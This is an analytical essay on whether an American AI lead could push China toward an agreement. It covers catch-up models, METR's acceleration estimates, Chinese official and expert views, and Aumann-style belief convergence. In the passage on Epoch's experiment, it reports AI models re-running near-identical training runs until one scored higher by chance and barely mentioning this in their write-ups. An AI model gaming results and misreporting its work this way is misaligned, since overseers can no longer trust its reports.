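The follower does research of its own and also picks up knowledge from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Gan had no measurement of how fast knowledge spreads, so the model infers it from two judgements by the AI Futures Project. One is that the follower is four to eight months behind, for which the model uses six. The other is that it would need about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up takes longer than the original delay because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. Let G be the gap in capability when the leader stops, a the speed of the follower's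 own research, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If a stays constant, the catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

For T to be twice the original delay, δG must be about 3.9 times a, so the follower gets about 80 per cent of its progress from the leader. The full model, in which research accelerates, gives 81 per cent, with diffusion closing 10.6 per cent of the gap each month. These figures are sensitive to the starting guesses. If catching up still takes 12 months, the share of progress that comes from the leader is 94 per cent for a delay of four months and 58 per cent for a delay of eight.

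Solving Gan's equations for a leader that never slows down puts the follower at only about 0.35 when the leader reaches 1, even though the follower learns a lot from it. By then the delay has shrunk a little, to about five months, while the gap in capability has grown elevenfold. On these assumptions, the lead behaves much more like a fixed delay than a fixed gap in capability. This result assumes that diffusion closes the same share of the gap each month, however good the AI becomes. If better AI also made copying faster, China would finish much closer.

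Gan's main result concerns a pause in which both countries stop improving their models but keep adding compute. The gap between them stays the same, but the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheated could close it. China would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Using assumed values for what each government gains from the deal and what inspections cost, Gan finds that the inspections needed to deter cheating become too expensive once China could catch up in less than 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9. Halving the cost of inspections would extend the limit to month 31.8, but Plan A's pause is meant to last five years, from 2035 to 2040.

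In the same model, a temporary lead might achieve little. Suppose China cheats from the first day of a three-year pause and overtakes the frozen American models, while the United States does nothing until the pause ends. After restarting, the United States still reaches the end of the scale first, in month 39.6, because China's own research runs at only 13 per cent of the American pace at the same capability and date. To make the cheating worth deterring, Gan has to assume that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it before either side finished.

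### How much AI speeds up AI research

The ten-fold figure is hypothetical, but some acceleration has already begun. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Donations fund it, and it takes no payment from the companies it studies, though they give it free use of their models, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

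Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR had a small team, equivalent to two or three full-time researchers, inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Their main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

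At that pace, an eight-month delay is worth about 15 months of progress at the old pace. But the estimate is fragile. Other reasonable analyses of the data give speedups anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, which would make the delay worth 11 months. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

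METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Outsiders have to take this partly on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

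The finding surprised many people who follow AI closely. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The acceleration is clear once unreleased models are included, but someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there was one jump, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change in pace.

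Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what the present doubling of pace implies, which helps show how hard it would be to reach ten times the old pace. Models improve because companies use more training compute and researchers find better algorithms. If compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If their labour and that compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the increase in labour today is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12 times.

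Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But each further speed-up is harder to achieve. Under the same squaring rule, improving algorithms ten times as fast would take a hundred times the labour, even before allowing for ideas that are harder to find. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. OpenAI, which tracks its own research, is more guarded. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company sees two possible limits, compute and the tasks that are hard to automate, which take up more of researchers' time as AI does the rest.

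Tests in which AI works alone show that much of that remaining work is still hard for it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment on inventing training methods. Epoch asked two models to find a method as good as a recent one by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the human method, and each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent once Epoch allowed for its slower training. Even that gain seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

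Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups made little or no mention of this, so a person would have to check everything they produced. Newer models that had probably seen the human method during training did better but still didn't match it, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar outcome in two case studies. Agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research projects, but the researchers behind those projects rejected both results.

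These tests don't contradict METR. AI that would fail on its own can still help a company work twice as fast if the company's researchers choose the questions and check the answers. A tenfold acceleration probably requires AI that can do both itself. Epoch's experiment covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have.

The evidence available outside the AI laboratories has changed quickly. In August, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined how records had improved over time on seven problems of computational efficiency, such as compressing text and training a small language model. It found no clear acceleration in any of them, though it found some in mathematics and in the discovery of software flaws. One of the seven was lowering the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work of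 multiplying tables of numbers grows as the tables get larger. In October, OpenAI published an AI-generated method that lowered the exponent from about 2.37 to 2.25.

### Why faster research might not bring dominance

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that very advanced AI could dominate a country that had only today's models, but they doubt that being slightly ahead would be enough. Suppose AI advances through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but it doesn't follow that it could dominate one at level 29. Whether a small lead is enough again depends on China's delay. If AI starts advancing through the levels ten times faster and China's delay stays the same in months, China will go from one level behind to ten. If China can copy fast enough to stay one level behind, the objection stands.

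China could also steal models it can't build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a cybersecurity scale on which only level five can keep out a determined great power. People generally put American AI companies at level two or three. A single theft could close the gap in models at once, though China would have fewer chips to run the stolen model on. If AI progress were ten times faster than before, that model would also fall behind in one month by what used to be ten months of progress, so China would have to keep stealing new ones.

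Even a large and lasting lead in research might take years to affect the balance of power. Sceptics quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) point out that inventions must still get through procurement and production. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied how earlier general-purpose technologies spread, think it unlikely that a country could turn AI quickly into military dominance. On this view, an army's strength depends mainly on large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. The main exception is software. An AI laboratory can use a better model in its own research immediately, and cyberattacks don't require manufacturing. Hacking is also the field where the best American models have most clearly beaten their Chinese rivals.

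China starts ahead where factories matter. It makes most of the world's batteries, generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and installs more industrial robots each year than all other countries combined. Suppose both countries want a new kind of drone that only advanced AI can design. The United States gets the design eight months before China but needs three years to build a large fleet, while China needs two. China's fleet is ready 32 months after the United States gets the design, four months before the American fleet.

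That example assumes that both countries build the same drone. With research running at ten times its old pace, the United States would have much better designs by the time its first fleet was ready, and it could update the software in drones it had already built. Better AI might also make American factories more productive, or find weapons that need little manufacturing. China's spare electricity does little for its AI until it has more chips, so its industry would protect it best if takeoff were slow. But even in a fast takeoff, the time needed to build weapons would help China. If any decisive weapon took at least three years to build, and China stayed eight months behind in AI, it would have comparable AI more than two years before the weapon was ready.

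Great power also doesn't guarantee control. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and still couldn't dictate to the Soviet Union. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where it failed to install or keep the governments it wanted despite being far stronger than its opponents. But these wars are better evidence about ruling a foreign country than about defeating one in a limited dispute, and China could lose a confrontation over Taiwan without anyone occupying Beijing. Mateusz also asks whether the United States could impose its values without doing unacceptable moral harm, though a Chinese planner might not count on American scruples.

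China's nuclear weapons are harder to overcome, because a country that can retaliate against American cities is difficult to coerce even if its AI is poor. Some analysts worry that superintelligent AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If Fearon is right, China could fall far behind in AI and still deter an invasion. But it couldn't plausibly threaten nuclear war over lost export markets or a cyberattack it couldn't trace, so it might keep its deterrent while losing much of its other power.

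## What Beijing sees and what it appears to believe

An American lead in AI could push China into an agreement only if China's leaders believed it existed and feared its consequences. Their beliefs are hard to know, partly because they deliberate in private and partly because outsiders often treat several distinct beliefs as one.

### Four separate beliefs

Someone in Beijing might believe any of the following:

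1. China is behind in AI.
2. The gap is growing.
3. Superintelligence is near.
4. Being second would be ruinous.

Fear of obsolescence requires the first, third and fourth. It doesn't strictly require the second, because even a constant delay becomes a large gap in capability once research speeds up. But someone who expects China to catch up soon has little reason to be afraid.

China's experience with the internet shows why it is easy to hold the first belief without the others. China came late to the internet and still built a huge digital economy on it. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, describes how this worked in the mid-2010s. The central government signalled what it wanted, local governments and private investors supplied the money, many projects failed, and the economy grew anyway. Singer thinks Beijing is now trying to repeat this with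 AI. An official who expects AI to resemble the internet can admit that American models are better and still expect China to gain as much from it as anyone.

Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, considers artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do nearly all the mental work humans can) a matter of "paramount strategic importance" but says nobody can predict when it will arrive. Someone with that view would want China to stay in the contest but would see no deadline for a deal. Lu's essay appears in a Tsinghua University collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

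### What the official plans show

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through the economy. Its main targets are 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, according to *China's New AI Plan* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The plan sets no goal for AGI. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar who helped to draft it, said the drafters agreed that "a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk".

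The 15th Five-Year Plan followed in March 2026 and guides policy until 2030. It mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan, but its only reference to AGI is a phrase about exploring ways to develop it. Specialists disagree about what that phrase means. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of comments on the plan, the analyst Paul Triolo takes it to mean AGI. The writer Johanna Costigan translates it as "general-purpose AI" and points out that the government's work report for the year left it out, which suggests a long-term goal. The Chinese term can mean either. Lu says that China's strategic documents don't explicitly use the concept of AGI.

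Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI to strengthen the economy and public services, and are not trying to achieve AGI (Chan, 2026). He also said that Chinese models lagged by "several months or more". He described the Chinese as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" in June on Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026).

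Others think Beijing is more focused on beating the United States than this suggests. On the same podcast, David Edelman, who advised President Obama on technology, said American politicians often use the idea of a race to justify their policies, whereas in China it is "more baked into the dynamic". Martin Chorzempa, an economist who contributed to the DigiChina forum, finds striking similarities between the Five-Year Plan and the Trump administration's AI plan. The Chinese plan is full of military metaphors and talk of winning "the strategic initiative".

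But neither says that Beijing is racing towards AGI, and Edelman agrees with Chan that China is pursuing applications. Beijing could badly want to win at AI without believing that winning means building superintelligence.

The plans are better evidence of what leaders want officials to do than of what the leaders themselves fear. The AI Plus plan doesn't mention the military, though China's armed forces are certainly interested in AI, so the fact that it also omits superintelligence doesn't prove that the leadership has dismissed the idea.

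### What the spending shows

Spending is harder to fake than a speech, but it depends on what a country can afford as well as what it believes. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. The four biggest American spenders plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. Chan, who gives these figures, attributes China's focus on cheap and widely used AI partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to its shortage of chips and capital. A government that expected superintelligence soon but couldn't get enough chips might look much the same from outside.

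Cases where Beijing had a choice are therefore more revealing. In spring 2026 Washington allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200s each. The H200 is a powerful AI chip, though not the latest. If all of them had bought the maximum, China would have received about 750,000 chips, more than Epoch AI's middle estimate of what smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. Yet Nvidia had delivered none by late May, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). President Trump said that China had chosen not to approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips.

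The Fudan researchers blame American licensing rules for some of the delay. They also say Beijing objects that the US government would take a share of the revenue, that someone might tamper with the chips when they pass through the United States for testing, and that China would come to depend on a supplier Washington could cut off.

These objections make sense if the contest will last for decades. They would matter less to a government that expected superintelligence within three or four years and needed as much compute as it could get. Beijing's hesitation over the H200 is therefore some of the best evidence that it doesn't think superintelligence is near. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a government that expected a crisis would have even more reason to fear chips its rival could disable.

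China's own chip programme also suggests a long schedule. Chan compares its scale to the Manhattan Project. Chinese chipmakers hope to raise production of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a year to 100,000 within one to two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the machine needed for the most advanced chips, but commercial use is probably years away. Beijing clearly worries about depending on American technology and is spending heavily to end that dependence, but it is planning for the 2030s.

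### How far behind Chinese experts think they are

Most Chinese experts admit that China is behind. Even Guancha, a news site known for its nationalism, concedes in *What Difficulties Does China Face in Competing with US AI?* (2026) that Chinese models still trail the best American ones. In June, Huxiu's *Judging the Gap Between Chinese and American Large Models in 2026* argued that Chinese models were not, in general, a whole generation behind. The writer, Wang Lingyi, thought China had roughly caught up in small models and everyday conversation in Chinese, but would need another one to two years to catch up in long, complex programming tasks. That is longer than most American estimates of the overall gap.

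They disagree much more about whether the gap is growing. The Fudan University researchers wrote in May that it was narrowing and cited Stanford's figure of 2.7 per cent. In July Huang (2026), in *The China–US AI Gap Is Still Widening*, argued the opposite and called the competition a knockout contest in which China must not be eliminated. Huang thought the competition would affect China's freedom of action on its "most important" question of sovereignty, which presumably means Taiwan. This comes closer than most Chinese commentary to the fear that Plan A relies on. But a country in second place hasn't been eliminated, so even Huang's position is compatible with China trailing the United States for years.

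The heads of Chinese AI companies know the technology better than the scholars do, and some are more ambitious than the official plans. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said publicly that he wants to create AGI. In June Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, predicted that China would have a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos by the end of the year. Tang had a commercial interest in saying so, but by October Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had nearly matched GPT-5.5 at hacking.

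By December the mood had changed in at least part of the industry. In the column *Why Are American Large Models Ahead Again?*, the AI entrepreneur Qi (2026) noted that no Chinese model was in the top ten on the latest Artificial Analysis index. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was twelfth with 47 points, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65. Qi suspected that the cause went beyond chips and distillation, and that American companies might be starting to use AI to build better AI. This is very close to the mechanism that Plan A presents as a reason for Beijing to worry.

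However, the same Kimi model had ranked fourth before Artificial Analysis changed its tests at the end of October. The new tests include more real software engineering, scientific research and unpublished questions. Qi thought the change was reasonable and that the old tests had hidden part of the gap. Two weeks earlier, New Product Lab's *After Looking at a Hundred AI Start-ups* (2026), a column about Chinese investors, still cited Stanford's 2.7 per cent from March and called the gap almost negligible. An adviser in Beijing could find a respected index to support either view.

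### How China reacted to Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but said it would not release the model to the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. Instead, Anthropic gave access to a group of mostly American companies, including Microsoft and Google, so they could fix their software first. No Chinese company was in the group, and Anthropic later refused access to a Chinese think tank, Semafor reported in May.

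Few Chinese commentators doubted what Anthropic said about the model. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a set of translated reactions, describes the mood as closer to grudging respect than to skepticism. One Chinese security researcher joked that if Anthropic's account was true, half the people in the field should jump into a river.

Some people in the industry did change their view of the gap. Founder Park, a publication for Chinese entrepreneurs, argued that people expected Chinese companies to catch up soon because, for the past few years, anyone could buy access to the best models. If American companies stopped selling access, companies trying to catch up couldn't distil the models and would find it hard even to learn how they worked. Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC expected the gap in security technology to widen. They pointed out that Mythos had found serious flaws in software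 that Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals also use. American companies could get details of the flaws and help fixing them, while Chinese companies had to find the flaws themselves.

Policy researchers seem to have drawn a different lesson. In May Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by a participant in unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts, treated Mythos as a shock that might bring the two governments together. But it also said most studies showed the gap narrowing quickly, and cited Amodei's remark that China might be only six to 12 months behind. An American could take that remark as a warning that little time was left, while a Chinese official could find it reassuring.

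Mythos more clearly affected how officials saw the danger. By August, officials in Beijing believed that Americans could use models like Mythos as offensive weapons, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*. They asked why Anthropic had denied China access for normal purposes and were considering countermeasures. The report relies on unnamed sources, but it is some of the most direct evidence of what officials think in private.

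It shows fear of a weapon in American hands, which is different from fear that AI could escape human control. It is also different from fear of superintelligence, because Mythos could threaten Chinese power stations even if AI advanced no further.

Chinese leaders talk about the risk of losing control of AI. In July Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control. A month earlier a vice-minister at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, promised to do more to prevent AI risks and to explore cooperation on regulating the technology. Irene Zhang, a contributor to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, cites such statements as signs that the leadership's concern is genuine. But another contributor notes that Z.ai and Moonshot released powerful open models, apparently without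 close official scrutiny, and that the government doesn't seem to check new models for the ability to help with hacking or biological weapons.

Chinese officials also mean something different by "AI safety" from what Americans usually mean. The Geopolitechs writer found that Chinese policymakers and companies were mainly concerned with existing problems such as American chip controls, censorship rules, copyright and the regulation of humanlike chatbots. The Americans at the same meetings wanted to discuss models that deceive people or act on their own. There are exceptions, especially among scholars. In the Tsinghua collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao lists loss of control over advanced AI among the dangers that no country can handle alone.

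Kokotajlo's view that Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously therefore looks a little too strong. They take it seriously enough to mention it in major speeches, but they have shown little sign so far that they would slow their own companies because of it.

### How China reacted to the mathematical results

In the autumn there was a different kind of evidence, from mathematics. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours. On 6 October the company published 722 mathematical manuscripts. In November a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers.

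Chinese media covered these results widely and often with awe. The strongest came from models that nobody in China could use, which might seem likely to alarm Beijing. In August, Guancha had already used the headline of *For Just $2,000, AI Cracks Ten Top Mathematical Mysteries* (2026) to ask whether the singularity had arrived, the point at which AI progress escapes human control or understanding.

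But much of the coverage presented the story as a contest between machines and people. *AI Agents Solve a Millennium Problem in 88 Hours* (Zhang, 2026) reported the Navier–Stokes proof in the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily. In a comment below the article, an editor warned of a surprise attack by AI on every field and agreed with the mathematician Terence Tao that good questions would become scarcer than good answers. The editor didn't mention that the machines were American or that China had none to match them.

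Coverage of the October results was similar. New Yellow River's *OpenAI Says It Has Solved Over 300 Open Mathematical Problems* (2026) focused on the dispute among mathematicians over credit and checking. *Mathematical Big Bang!* (2026), from the popular Chinese technology outlet AI Era, came closer to the question of power. It quoted a mathematician in New York who complained that a few technology companies were monopolising the highest forms of human intelligence, but the complaint was not about China falling behind.

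So the results probably made more people in China believe that AI is extraordinarily powerful but did little to persuade them that the United States was pulling away. But newspaper coverage is only weak evidence of what officials think. Security officials could have drawn conclusions that no official newspaper would publish. Qi's column also shows that by December at least one person in the industry had connected faster American progress with AI improving itself.

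### What Beijing cannot observe

Beijing can follow American compute fairly well, because the big companies announce their spending and data centres are hard to hide. Plan A expresses the hope that Beijing will notice the American advantage, and this visibility makes that more likely. But Beijing can't easily see what companies do with that compute.

Unreleased models are the clearest example. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks before it was announced in April. OpenAI revealed the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof only when it published the result. *OpenAI's Internal Model Cracks a Millennium Problem in 88 Hours* (2026), from the Chinese financial news organisation Yicai, describes an OpenAI chart in which the model solved up to 48 per cent of a selected set of open mathematical problems, nearly three times the best score of the publicly released GPT-6 Astra.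 Until OpenAI published the proof, anyone in Beijing who judged the company by its public models would have badly underestimated it, at least in mathematics.

This blind spot grows as research speeds up, so Beijing would be least able to see the lead when it mattered most. Models usually gain 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so a company that keeps a model to itself for two months hides a little over two points of progress. If research ran ten times as fast, the same delay would hide 23 points, more than twice the recently measured gap between the two countries.

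The pace of research inside the companies is even harder to observe. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate it, and Beijing can read only the redacted report.

Espionage could fill some of these gaps. The White House restricted exports of Mythos partly because it feared that a group linked to China had gained access to the model, according to *China may have accessed Mythos* (2026), which summarises a Semafor report from June. If that happened, Beijing may know more about what the model could do than outsiders think. But a stolen model shows only what a company had on the day of the theft. To learn how fast the company was improving, China would need internal test results or a source among the researchers. Successful theft could even make Beijing complacent, since officials who think they can steal the next model have less reason to fear being a few months behind.

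American companies gain from making their models sound powerful, and Chinese readers know it. The Founder Park article that ChinaTalk translated imagined Amodei using fear of Mythos to collect protection money from companies that wanted to be safe. Officials will overestimate the American lead if they take every announcement literally, but if they assume that warnings like those about Mythos are marketing, they will discount the true ones too.

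Chinese companies have their own reasons to slant what they tell the government. One of the ChinaTalk writers points out that everyone with enough expertise to brief the Chinese government also has a stake in the AI race. A company seeking subsidies might say China is close to catching up and needs only a little more help, while one seeking access to foreign chips might say the gap is growing.

Even American offers to negotiate can be misread. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese observers believe that the United States seeks talks when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when it is overwhelming. They would read a proposal like Plan A as a sign that America was losing its advantage.

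Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the opposite in May. He argued that the two countries could discuss AI because the United States was in the lead and China was "substantially behind". The Fudan University researchers quote these remarks but interpret them as a way of negotiating from strength, and conclude that Washington had publicly accepted China as an equal competitor for the first time. They may be right that Bessent was posturing. But if Beijing treats such statements as tactics, American officials can't convince it that it is far behind just by saying so.

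### Different people in Beijing

Chinese officials have different jobs and different information, so they may not share one view of AI. The Singer and Chan accounts mainly describe officials on the economic side, who judge AI by what it does for factories, hospitals and growth. For them, a cheap model that is eight months old may be good enough.

Military planners have more reason to fear coming second. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the collection by Xiao and colleagues, writes that both countries fear falling behind in military AI and so invest faster. One danger Qi describes is that AI could help the stronger country find the weaker one's nuclear forces. The weaker country might then be tempted to use its weapons before losing them. This is close to the fourth belief and doesn't depend on superintelligence. But Qi also thinks neither side is likely to volunteer concessions on military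 AI, so the people most afraid of being second may be among the least willing to accept limits.

Security officials and companies also want different things. Reuters reported in July that regulators were considering restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Chinese companies have won users around the world by giving such models away, and Xi praised openness and called for human control in the same speech. ChinaTalk suggests that the benefits of openness, such as a better image abroad, are spread widely, while the harm from a dangerous model would fall on the security services. An incident like the one at Hugging Face would probably strengthen those services, but they might respond by restricting access to Chinese models and have no interest in an agreement with Washington.

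Nobody outside the leadership knows how it weighs these views, and it may also be hiding China's AI capabilities. Irene Zhang thinks that when China builds a model as capable as Mythos, the most likely outcome is that the state will keep it secret, as it did with its early nuclear and missile programmes. She gives this a 45 per cent chance, while three of her colleagues put it at between 10 and 20 per cent. There are no reliable estimates of how much AI compute China has, and satellite photographs of a data centre don't show which chips are inside. If Beijing came to believe that superintelligence was near, it might start a secret programme without changing its public plans, and outsiders who rely on those plans would still conclude that it was interested only in applications.

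## Why the two sides' beliefs may not converge

China's leaders don't appear to expect superintelligence soon, but they could change their minds. The argument for a deal assumes that if the American lead will be decisive, Beijing will recognize this from the evidence while there is still time to negotiate. The AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, made the same assumption about countries in general. It predicted that the leading country would by default gain a decisive advantage, "prompting others to push for an international agreement", but other countries would respond this way only if they noticed the advantage.

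### The agreement theorem

The best theoretical support for this assumption is Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). It proves that under certain conditions two people cannot knowingly hold different estimates of an event's probability, even if they have seen quite different evidence.

The two main conditions are that the people have a common prior, which means they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information, and that their current estimates are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

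Aumann illustrates this with a coin that may be biased. Two people consider every possible bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other their estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

The proof is short. Let C be everything that is common knowledge between the two, and A the event in question. Whatever private information the first person might have received, consistent with C, their estimate would be q₁. The average over all those possibilities is therefore also q₁, and that average is simply the probability of A given C. The same reasoning applies to the second person's estimate, q₂, so

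q₁ = P(A | C) = q₂

Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. In another of Aumann's examples, there are four equally likely situations, and the event happens in situations 1 and 4. Ann can tell only whether she is in one of the first two situations or one of the last two. Bob can tell only whether he is in situation 4. If the truth is situation 1, Ann's estimate is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. They come to agree if they announce their estimates in turn. When Bob says 1/3, Ann learns that they aren't in situation 4. If they were in situation 3, her estimate would now fall to zero, so when she repeats 1/2, Bob can rule out situation 3 and move to 1/2 as well.

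Later economists found the same result in many other models of people exchanging beliefs. *Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks* (2012) reviews this work and remarks that it seems to take "a pathological model" for people who reason by the rules of probability to keep disagreeing once they interact. On this view, two governments that talk long enough should reach the same estimate of how much the American lead matters.

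### Which conditions fail

The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people should disagree only because they have different information. Aumann admits that this seems to conflict with experience, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly about probabilities.

Even forecasters who work together and study the same data can disagree about when takeoff will start and how long it will last. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the forecasts that two of the scenario's authors, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, held in February. Kokotajlo's middle estimate was that AI would fully automate coding in 2029 and that superintelligence would follow about a year later. Lifland's was that coding would be fully automated in the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years after that. Washington and Beijing will find it much harder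 to agree than two colleagues do.

The two governments probably start from different assumptions as well. An official who watched China come late to the internet and still prosper will be hard to persuade that second place in AI would be ruinous. Even if that experience counts as evidence, the official would struggle to convey twenty years of it to the other side in a meeting.

Common knowledge is an even bigger problem. Aumann says that two people's estimates become common knowledge if they share them and trust each other. Neither government publishes a probability that the American lead will be decisive, and neither would simply believe the other's figure. In a comment under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critic of Plan A says that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, each side knows that the other has radar, and each knows that the other knows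 this. The critic compares the signs of an AI takeoff to a panel of experts who are notorious for disagreeing.

Even an honest estimate doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. In Aumann's coin example, a person who tosses once and sees heads arrives at 2/3, and so does one who tosses four times and sees three heads. If an American official told Beijing that the lead was 90 per cent likely to be decisive, Beijing wouldn't know whether the official had seen a secret model or read a persuasive article. Aumann's theorem implies that further rounds of exchange would eventually bring the two sides to agree, but only if every round were honest.

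### Two governments, one piece of evidence

A calculation with invented numbers shows how slowly beliefs can converge even when both governments reason perfectly. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the lead will be decisive and Beijing thinks there is a 0.1 probability. Both then see something that is five times likelier if the lead will be decisive than if it won't. Bayes' rule gives each side's new belief:

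new odds = old odds × 5

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Washington's odds rise from 1.5 to 7.5, a probability of 0.88, and Beijing's rise from 0.11 to 0.56, a probability of 0.36.

| Evidence seen | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| One item | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Two items | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Three items | 0.99 | 0.93 |

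After one piece of evidence, the two sides' estimates are no closer than when they started, although Beijing's has more than tripled. An American who saw that Beijing still thought the claim was probably false might wrongly conclude that it had ignored the evidence. A second piece of evidence of the same strength brings the estimates much closer.

But this assumes that Beijing takes the evidence at face value. If it distrusts the source and treats the first item as only 1.5 times as likely if the lead will be decisive as if it won't, its estimate that the lead will be decisive rises from 0.10 to just 0.14.

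It doesn't take extreme suspicion to weaken evidence that much. Suppose the item is an alarming announcement by an American AI company. An honest company would make it with a probability of 50 per cent if the lead will be decisive and 10 per cent if it won't, which is where the factor of five comes from. Beijing thinks there is a 41 per cent chance that the company would make such announcements whatever the truth, perhaps for publicity. The factor is then

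(0.41 + 0.59 × 0.5) / (0.41 + 0.59 × 0.1) ≈ 1.5

More alarming announcements from the same company would lower Beijing's estimate of the chance that the lead will be decisive, from 14 per cent to 13 after the second and 12 after the third. Even if the lead will be decisive, an honest company would make two alarming announcements out of two only a quarter of the time, so the second makes Beijing more suspicious that the company always raises the alarm. By contrast, if six unrelated sources each provided evidence that multiplied the odds of a decisive lead by 1.5, Beijing's estimate would pass 50 per cent with the sixth.

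### When more evidence produces agreement

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two people who start with very different beliefs will almost certainly come to make the same predictions about the future, provided they see the same events and agree about which events are possible. The second condition matters because updating on evidence multiplies a prior probability by some factor, so a probability of zero stays at zero. An official who is certain that superintelligence is impossible will never learn otherwise from evidence, though few people in Beijing seem to be that certain.

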